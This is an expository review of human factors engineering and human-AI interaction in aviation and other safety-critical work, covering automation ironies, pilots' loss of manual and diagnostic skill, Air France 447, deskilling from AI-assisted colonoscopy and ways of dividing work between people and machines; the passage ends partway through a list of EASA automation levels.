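# Human factors engineering and human-AI interaction in aviation and other safety-critical operations

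## What operators do and what has been automated

Human factors engineering is the design of equipment, tasks and training around measured human abilities and limits. It took shape during the Second World War, when British and American psychologists began to study why trained crews kept making mistakes with new machines. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts the best-known early case. In 1943, Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated why crews of the B-17 bomber and two other types so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls sat side by side and looked nearly identical. On the C-47 transport they were farther apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, mechanics put a small rubber-tired wheel on the landing gear lever and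 a wedge on the flap lever, and crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground. Roscoe wrote largely from memory, half a century later, and gives no counts, so the best evidence in his account that the layout caused the error is the comparison with the C-47.

After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, also at Wright Field, collected 460 accounts of such errors with controls. They concluded, as quoted in Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), that better design and placement of controls could substantially reduce the number. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a press account of what seems to be the same survey, reported that half the errors involved using the wrong control and one in eight involved confusing the flaps with the wheels. Fitts and Jones analysed another 270 accounts, of errors with instruments and signals,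 in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). In 48 of these, the pilot misread an instrument that required combining two or more pointers, or a pointer and a rotating dial; 36 of those were altimeters misread by 1,000 feet. In 47, the pilot read an indication backwards and so made the problem worse. Pilots at every level of experience reported such errors, which counts against blaming them on poor selection or training.

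Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, calculated how little a better machine helps when most of the error is human. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the machine contributes a root-mean-square error of 10 and the person 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51, and a perfect machine would reduce it by only 2 per cent. Designers can reduce human error by changing the equipment, as Chapanis did, or they can automate the task. Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Fitts's calculation no longer applies once the person's job is to watch the machine, because their errors are then no longer independent.

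### Cockpit, operations room, control room

An airliner normally has two pilots. One flies while the other monitors, works the radio and reads checklists. The autopilot does most of the steering, moving the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed. The flight management system, a computer that stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, calculates a path and a speed for each stage of the flight and sends them to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets. Pilots usually take off by hand and engage the autopilot soon afterwards. The autopilot can also land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports.

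Pilots enter and check the route, choose the settings, lower the flaps and gear, agree on changes with air traffic control, and take over when the automation fails or does something they did not intend. They also still make the decisions that depend on facts outside the aircraft. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, gives the example of a storm that closes both the destination and the planned alternate. A crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find another airport, because they have to weigh fuel, runway length, whether the airline has a ground-handling contract there, and how the passengers will continue their journey.

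Air traffic control has automated far less of the decision-making. Controllers keep aircraft apart by radioing instructions called clearances. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed staff. Each block of airspace, or sector, has a controller who directs the aircraft inside it and a planner who coordinates their movement to and from neighbouring sectors. Controllers must qualify on each sector before working it, and in Britain they must control for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified.

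Air traffic controllers' computers display radar tracks and flight details, and conflict detection tools warn of aircraft whose paths will bring them too close. In upper airspace, these tools base their predictions on the clearances that controllers have issued. The predictions are reliable only if pilots follow those clearances, so a person or another tool has to monitor what the aircraft actually do. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers knew from experience and from colleagues which situations to check again, compared one tool with another when in doubt, and had learned in training never to rely on tools alone. The controller still makes the decision and gives the instruction, so human factors engineers call these systems decision support tools.

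In a nuclear control room, the division of work between operators and automation depends largely on how fast something must happen. Automatic controllers keep pressures, temperatures and water levels steady in normal running. If a critical measurement passes a fixed limit, the protection system automatically inserts the control rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produces several per cent of the full-power heat, so emergency cooling must start automatically if normal cooling fails. Designers generally try to ensure that the crew doesn't have to take any essential action in the first minutes of an emergency.

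After that, the crew has to establish what went wrong, confirm that the automatic steps happened, and bring the plant to a stable state. A single fault can set off many alarms, most of which stem from a few causes. Operators follow written emergency procedures, commonly with a supervisor reading each step aloud while others report readings and work the equipment. The procedures include a good deal of diagnosis that engineers did in advance, but operators still have to judge whether a procedure fits the plant's actual condition.

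### Supervisory control and workload

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. A chapter published by Taylor & Francis describes the operator as acting on the process through a computer, which has sensors to measure the process and effectors to change it. The computer runs a fast inner loop of measuring, comparing with the target and correcting, while the person runs a slower outer loop. Sheridan divided that outer loop into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. A pilot does most of these within a few minutes when programming a descent, watching the aircraft begin it, seeing that it will arrive too high and extending the speed brakes.

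Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, listed aircraft, ships, chemical works and nuclear plants among the settings for supervisory control. They noted that a single decision can have very serious consequences and that the operator must absorb a lot of information quickly. There is less agreement on how broadly to define supervisory control. The National Research Council's workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, recommended using a strict definition alongside broader ones. Under a strict definition, the computer must close a control loop by itself. An autopilot does this, but a conflict detection tool does not, because its output affects an aircraft only if a controller gives an instruction and a pilot follows it. Applying evidence about pilots monitoring autopilots to controllers using advisory tools therefore requires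 some justification.

Airlines, control agencies and manufacturers often cite workload to justify automation. Workload is the demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity at that moment, so traffic that a rested controller can handle may overwhelm a tired one. Too little demand also causes problems because attention drifts. Kirwan expects AI assistance to bring more quiet periods followed by intense ones, especially if the AI suddenly stops working. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the work left to people harder.

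Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers estimate it in three ways:

- **Ratings.** The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the American space agency. After a task the operator scores six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went. In the full version the operator also compares the six in pairs, 15 pairs in all, choosing the one that mattered more. The overall score is Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) / 15, where rᵢ is a rating and wᵢ the number of times the operator chose that item. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average. The index is cheap, but it relies on memory, and one pilot's 60 need not equal another's, so it works best for comparing the same people under different conditions.
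- **Secondary tasks.** The operator does the main job and also, say, presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest less spare capacity. The extra task can itself disturb the main one, and a sensible pilot in difficulty will ignore it.
- **Physiological signals.** Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity give a continuous record without interrupting anyone. Roscoe traces the approach in flight back to 1939, when Alexander Williams took a polygraph into the air and correlated pilots' bodily responses with their performance. These signals also change with fear, exertion and lighting. Kirwan adds a practical obstacle: pilots may object to recordings that could bear on their medical fitness to fly.

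Workload measures can disagree. An operator who tries harder may keep performance steady while workload ratings rise, so a study that reports only performance can miss an increase in workload.

### Automation that learns from data

The autopilot and the reactor protection system are conventional automation. Engineers wrote out what the machine should do, and it responds the same way to the same inputs. Kirwan observes that a software analyst can account for the code, though it may be intricate. An AI-based system is automation whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from data or machine reasoning, rather than entirely from rules written by designers. In machine learning, engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on that measure.

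A conventional system tends to fail at limits that its designers could in principle list, even if they overlooked some. A learned system can instead fail on a case that looks ordinary to a pilot but differs from the training data in a way nobody thought to check. Kirwan lists biased data, rare "edge" cases and invented answers among the known weaknesses of learned systems.

Pilots can find both conventional automation and learned systems hard to understand, but someone can usually trace a conventional system's logic afterwards and teach it to later trainees. Kirwan doubts that any amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow how a learned system arrived at its advice, and concludes that designers must add an explanation in operational terms. Experiments can test whether such explanations help.

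Updates are also a problem because retraining can change a tool's output for inputs that nobody meant to affect. In a conventional program, engineers who change one rule can at least list the change and test what depends on it. The British controllers took years to learn when to double-check a tool, and a retrained version could immediately make some of that knowledge wrong.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Many cockpit instruments show a warning flag when they lose their signal, but an answer invented by a language model can look just like a sound one. Kirwan also warns that users may feel they are dealing with a person, which matters when the tone of an answer affects how carefully they check it.

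People in the field disagree about how much AI differs from earlier automation. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes the AI now in aviation as "just more automation", because pilots and controllers remain in command, and predicts that the real change will come when systems choose and carry out their own tasks. This seems right about authority but is less convincing about opacity, which Kirwan finds even in systems with little autonomy.

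### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory tasks are the best way to isolate a cause. In one experiment in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947), people worked four handles on a mock-up in response to pairs of coloured lights. The experimenter changed the position of the handles, or both their position and shape, and counted correct responses over four one-minute trials. Because everything else was held constant, a difference in scores suggests that the handles caused it. Laboratory results may not predict performance on the job, however. Fitts's 1949 review describes a study in which people with unlimited time recognised warning symbols on road signs from 800 feet or more, while drivers on an unfamiliar road called out similar signs only at 200 to 400 feet.

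A full simulator study reproduces much of the job. Licensed crews use real procedures on working replicas, and researchers can stage emergencies too rare or dangerous to try in the air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, says in *Aerospace Human Factors Research* that one of its laboratory groups can replicate more than 95 per cent of the national airspace system. But crews in a simulator expect something to happen, so they react faster than they would in real operations. Professional pilots are also expensive, so samples are often small.

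Field observation records what people do on ordinary days, including what the manual leaves out. Fitts describes how Julien Christensen recorded what navigators and radar operators were doing every five seconds through 15-hour flights to work out how much time each activity took. Procter and Rouncefield used a looser version of this approach to study controllers. However, observers seldom see an emergency and cannot rerun the day with a different tool.

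Researchers use incident reports to study rare problems. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up in the 1970s, gives pilots immunity, with a few exceptions, for reporting their own mistakes. The reports reveal problems that designers did not anticipate. Researchers cannot use them to calculate how often problems occur, because people choose what to report and cannot report errors they never noticed. The same limit applies to Fitts and Jones's 730 accounts.

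Accident investigations give the most detailed account of a single event. Investigators combine flight or plant recordings with wreckage, interviews and maintenance records, and can often reconstruct what the operators saw and did second by second. One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a particular chain of failures can occur. But because investigators know the outcome, a clue the operators missed looks more obvious than it was at the time. To learn how many other crews missed the same clue and landed safely, investigators would need records of uneventful flights, which airlines collect but seldom publish.

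## The ironies of automation and the loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument about how automation affects the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator.

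### What is left for the operator

Bainbridge began with the designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so wants to automate as much of their work as possible. But designers make errors too, and some of those errors later cause trouble in operation. Designers also can't automate a task they can't specify, so operators are left with those tasks. The tasks weren't chosen to suit a person, and designers may have given little thought to how to support the operators who do them.

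The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system, and to take over or call someone more experienced if it goes wrong. People are poor at monitoring for rare events, and Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated observers lost effective visual attention after about half an hour. Alarms can do this monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. A traditional remedy for inattention was to make operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

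Even an attentive operator can't check in real time that a control computer is following its rules, because companies install these computers to decide faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if a company automated a decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, there is little reason to trust human judgement to review it.

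Operators need both manual and mental skill to take over from automation. Bainbridge described how experienced operators move a process smoothly from one level to another with few adjustments, whereas beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. That operator must wait to see the effect of each adjustment, and may struggle to tell a fault in the plant from a misjudged correction. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

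Mental skills also depend on practice. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, operators draw on what they know about how the process behaves. They learn this by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily the more they use it, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the industry was relying on skills that later generations would never acquire. Operators who have not been controlling a process also need time to work out its current state.

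Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in operator training. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it, while operators in a plant that rarely needs them to intervene get almost none.

Bainbridge cited studies of process operators for parts of this argument, but much of it is reasoning, and she ran no experiment for the paper. Researchers have since tested the premise that unused skills decay, mostly by studying airline pilots in simulators.

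### Hand-flying

*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a report by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, warned that crews of highly automated aircraft might no longer have the skills to react properly when the automation failed. Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009) described an accident that fits this concern. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly good weather decided to fly the approach by hand. They left on the flight director, which displays steering commands, but did not select its approach mode, so it never prompted them to descend. When they found they were slightly high, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data, the basic instrument readings without steering commands.

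The crew had enough distance left to correct the error, but the aircraft repeatedly deviated from the approach path, lost too much speed, landed heavily with its nose high and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft and identified the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

Ebbatson tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator to find out how their skill varied with practice. Each flew with one engine shut down and without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They had to follow the instrument landing system's radio beams towards the runway through cloud and a crosswind, then climb away because they could not see the runway. An examiner rated 78 per cent as flying to the standard the airline wanted and 22 per cent as tolerable but noticeably weaker. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed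 with the first on 15. None of the pilots had failed the licence check they took just before the test.

Total flying hours bore no relation to any measure of performance, but recent practice was related to some measures. Pilots had hand-flown between none and ten approaches in the previous month, and those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44). Some caution is needed because Ebbatson compared practice with about 74 measures of performance, of which about four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. Twelve passed for recent practice, more than chance would readily explain. It is less certain that practice caused the better flying, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

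That problem is smaller when the airline's schedule determines how much practice pilots get. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and rostered them for the test, so the study did not depend on confident volunteers. The captains had more than four times the flying hours, about 15,000 against 3,400, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, against 16.6 for the first officers. Near the end of a 45-minute flight, the autopilot failed and each pilot had to fly the approach on raw data. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits used in licence tests. The captains' average deviations from the ideal path were also more than twice as large.

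These captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school much longer ago and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) separated some of these influences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. The two fleets still flew different aircraft, but age and rank now seem unlikely to explain the gap.

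Two other studies seem to disagree about how bad the problem is. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, concluded that such skills were mostly intact. Their 16 volunteers were active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

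On the arrival, those pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8 per cent of the time with the autopilot, 23 per cent when hand-flying with the flight director and 15 per cent on raw data. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots a real difference could easily go undetected. Casner and colleagues also set a more lenient standard. They counted a departure from the landing beams only if the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues set the limit at one dot, well short of that. The results suggest that pilots who rarely hand-fly lose precision well before they lose the basic ability to control the aircraft.

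None of these researchers followed the same pilots as their practice declined, so "loss" remains an inference from comparing different people.

### Navigation and diagnosis

Skills that depend on thinking ahead seem to fade faster. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues built on this experiment by asking whether airline pilots, who fly constantly, would maintain those skills by following along while a computer navigates.

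Researchers switched off the flight management computer and asked 16 pilots to navigate by radio beacons, a skill all had learned in training but none had practised since. Fifteen could tune the beacon correctly, but only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Most remembered how to work the equipment. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

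The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults and introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five then strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When blocked sensors made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set off at most two warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half set off between four and 13.

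Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes during normal flight to ask whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when automation is on gradually lose the skills they no longer practice. Perhaps some people are more distractible, which would produce the same correlations without any loss of skill. The simulated flights were also harder than real ones in one respect, because the other pilot had been told not to point out problems.

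Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to decay. This evidence suggests that well-learned manual flying skills last better than her argument implies, at least in pilots who learned to fly before they relied on automation. The evidence gives more support to her concern about diagnosis.

### Air France 447

People often cite Air France flight 447 as proof that pilots have forgotten how to fly. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, later recovered the flight recorders from the seabed and published its *Final Report* (2012).

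The copilot who was flying made excessive roll inputs and pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, before the captain returned, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of their lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the warning or the stall. The aircraft descended for more than three minutes before hitting the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

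Poor handling clearly contributed, but it is less clear that the pilots had lost a skill. AVweb reported that neither copilot had been trained to hand-fly the aircraft at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. Flying by hand in thin air calls for gentler inputs than flying near the ground, and airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so the copilots may never have learned how to do it. More hand-flown landings would not have taught them how the aircraft handles in the cruise, so the remedy depends on whether the skill was lost or never learned. An interim report in 2011 had already recommended mandatory training in high-altitude manual flying. The Independent reported that Air France responded by defending the crew's professionalism.

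The investigators found other causes. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the violent control inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" when the autopilot disconnected. The cockpit did not directly display the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have revealed the stall. BEA also pointed out that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, because the computer then treated its data as invalid. The warning could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action could appear to make things worse.

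The probes were also a known problem, and with better ones the crew might never have had to take over. Airbus and Air France had recognised the probes' deficiencies, and work to modify the aircraft had begun two days before the crash. AVweb quotes the investigators' finding that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had confirmed the severity of such failures but decided not to require a change of probe.

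The accident fits Bainbridge's account, in which people with little relevant practice must suddenly take over in unusual conditions. It is weaker evidence that skills decay through disuse. The simulator results suggest that this crew's confusion was not unique, since 15 of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues came close to a stall when their airspeed readings failed. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning.

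### Skill after help from AI

Automation can reduce practice even when it takes over only part of a task. In 1983 Bainbridge noted that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice at working things out for themselves. The most direct recent evidence for this comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor searches. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool in late 2021, and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The centres used AI for only some examinations after introducing it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its arrival.

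In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

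The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, with no comparison group of centres that never introduced it, so it cannot exclude the effects of other changes over the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Detection with AI in the later period was about 25 per cent, also below the original unaided rate. That makes it more likely that something other than skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

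Three months also seems a short time for experts to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have grown used to the prompts and searched less actively without them. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they stopped expecting help. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing all of them unaided, immediately and again after a break.

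Air traffic control has no comparable data yet. Procter and Rouncefield considered two ways of using AI agents in British control rooms. In one, the agent recommends actions and the controller accepts or rejects them. In the other, the agent controls the sector and the controller intervenes only when its proposed action seems wrong. They think the second arrangement poses the greater risk to skill, because controllers would no longer routinely use their full range of abilities. Despite its limits, the colonoscopy study is a reason to monitor skill under the first arrangement too.

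Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has extended the argument to learned systems. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, set out five ironies, which Havtil's *Five AI paradoxes* later presented to readers of Norway's offshore safety regulator:

- AI is still not very intelligent, and cannot cope with many of the situations for which people want to use it.
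- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI-based system is, the harder it is for people to understand.
- The more capable it is, the less people develop their own ways of compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to see its limitations and biases, and so to know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

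The first and third are close to Bainbridge's original argument. Automation has gaps, and the better it works, the less practice people get at filling them. The second is partly new. Bainbridge worried that operators could not keep up with a computer's decisions, but she assumed its rules were fixed and that someone could learn them, an assumption that retraining undermines.

Endsley's fourth and fifth ironies add the most. A bias that a system picked up from its training data may shape the operator's own decisions. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a fluent wrong answer is hard to recognize as a failure. Endsley's ironies describe tendencies, however. Systems that fit the phrase "the more intelligent" vary a lot, since developers can make a capable system easier to understand.

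### Objections

Flying became much safer in the decades when automation spread. Even Leonidov (2025), who is concerned about skill loss, accepts in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that automation improves safety overall. Better engines, ground-proximity warnings and simulator training also contributed, so the fall in accidents doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. But anyone who claims that the loss of skill has outweighed the benefits of automation has to explain why accidents became rarer.

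A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose pilots must rescue 100 flights in every million and fail once in 100 attempts, which causes one accident per million flights. Automation then reduces the rescues needed to ten per million, but lack of practice doubles the failure rate to two in 100. Accidents fall from 1 to 0.2 per million flights, even though pilots have become worse at rescues. Bainbridge's argument is about the failure rate, and so about the remaining risk, which would halve if pilots regained their old skill.

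Reviewers have generally found that better technology did not solve the problem she described. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the ironies persisted despite faster and more reliable machines. In "Still Unresolved After All These Years" (2018), Barry Strauch reviewed how well her paper had held up and reached a similar conclusion. He saw later accidents as confirming her predictions, but accident reports rarely include crews who took over from the automation successfully.

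In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker applied the idea of irony to human factors engineering itself. They argue that the field has treated people as unreliable machine parts and has tried to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and automation. But real work always differs from what designers and managers imagined, so operators have to improvise. Measures to suppress variation can therefore increase the need for it. For example, hospital teams that Cook and Woods studied in 1996 had to work out an elaborate setup routine before each heart operation to make a new monitoring system usable.

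This is consistent with Bainbridge, who found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. It challenges the usual response to skill loss, which is to drill people in set manoeuvres. But Hollnagel and Dekker offer little guidance on how much variation is safe, and variation includes lapses like those of the pilots who strayed 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

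### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. In 2013 the FAA recommended the airline equivalent, a policy that lets or encourages pilots to hand-fly in suitable conditions. Eleven of the 16 pilots surveyed by Casner and colleagues at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The researchers thought this probably wasn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot only has to follow the flight director's steering commands.

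Hand-flying with passengers aboard also has risks. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22" because switching off the automation increases their workload and the chance of an error, while leaving it on lets their skills decay. The A321 struck the runway on an approach its crew had chosen to fly by hand. Airlines can reduce the risk by limiting practice to good weather and quiet airspace.

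Long-haul crews have few landings to share, so permission to hand-fly helps them less. Haslbeck and Hörmann proposed giving them extra training, moving them between long-haul and short-haul work more often, or having them fly both in the same period. Leonidov cites evidence that pilots with plenty of hand-flying experience in light aircraft often have stronger basic skills when they first move to an automated cockpit. It is less certain that weekend flying maintains an airline captain's ability to handle a large jet.

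The content of simulator sessions matters more than their number. All the pilots tested by Haslbeck and colleagues had four sessions a year, yet the long-haul captains flew less accurately than the first officers. The captains' recent sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the three failures. They suggested that airlines might be rehearsing only a few familiar faults.

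Bainbridge had anticipated this problem. Instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies, using faults known to the instructor but unfamiliar to the trainee. Learning fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, but a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Casner and colleagues say there is good evidence that desktop simulators may be enough to maintain skills such as navigation. The skills that seem to fade fastest are therefore relatively cheap to practise. Casner and colleagues also considered encouraging pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubted that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

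Regulators can also set minimum practice requirements. Casner and colleagues report that under US rules, a private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, while the limit for flying on instruments is six months. These rules are easy to check, as is the British controllers' 14 hours a month, but they all measure time or recency rather than skill. None of the studies here establishes how much practice is enough, and the right amount probably differs between handling the controls and diagnosing a fault.

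AI agents would make the British rule harder to interpret. If an agent controls the sector while a person supervises, a controller could log 14 hours with hardly any practice at controlling traffic. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work, so regulators would need to specify how many of the hours must be hands-on. Practice on live traffic may also become hard to arrange. Controllers already could not manage current traffic without their tools, and agencies are considering AI partly to handle more of it. If traffic grows beyond what a person can control without an agent, the agency will have to reduce traffic during practice sessions or hold the sessions in a simulator.

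## Dividing the work between person and machine

In Procter and Rouncefield's two arrangements for air traffic control, an AI agent either recommends actions or takes them itself. Human factors engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. They have produced lists, scales and methods for it since 1951, but they still disagree about how far designers can use these tools to predict what operators will do.

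### The Fitts list

In 1951 Paul Fitts edited an 84-page report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. He and nine co-authors, including Chapanis, compared people with the machines of the time in 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full. In shortened form, they are:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
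|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
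| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Suppose two aircraft are on converging paths. On a literal reading of the list, a computer should calculate how close they will come, and the controller should decide which one to turn, because that may depend on a storm or on how busy the next sector is. Control rooms divide the work roughly this way today.

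The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Many engineers treated it as a set of rules, but the original report was more cautious. It warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and recognised that cost, training and the maintenance of skills might also matter. Some entries are now out of date, since computers store far more than any person can remember and the colonoscopy tools in the Polish study detect visual patterns.

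De Winter and Dodou also collected the main criticisms of the list. It leaves out fatigue, motivation and the organisation around the operator. It gives no guidance on tasks that people and machines can both do well, or that neither can, and it assumes that each task stays with one or the other. Applying it rigorously would also require extensive data on how people perform in the conditions of each new design. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

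De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that designers automate a task mainly because a machine does it better. They note that more detailed models tend to apply to fewer situations and have often been tested only in laboratories. This is a reasonable defence of the list as an explanation, but it is less help to someone designing a conflict tool. That designer may already know that the computer calculates better, and needs to know how controllers will perform once it does the calculating.

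### Levels and stages

Assigning whole tasks to one side or the other leaves out the many ways of sharing them. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
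4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

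These levels describe who decides and who acts, but a computer can also help earlier. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do much of one stage and very little of another. In *What to Automate* (2013), Taylor and colleagues call the stage the "type" of automation, to distinguish it from the level.

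The European regulator has a separate scale for AI-based systems. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific:

- **Level 0, "non-decisional information automation".** AI helps to acquire and analyse information, without direct interaction with the end user and without any link to decision-making.
- **Level 1, "AI augmentation and assistance".** AI supports people in acquiring information, analysing it or making decisions.
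- **Level 2, "human-AI cooperation or collaboration".** The system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
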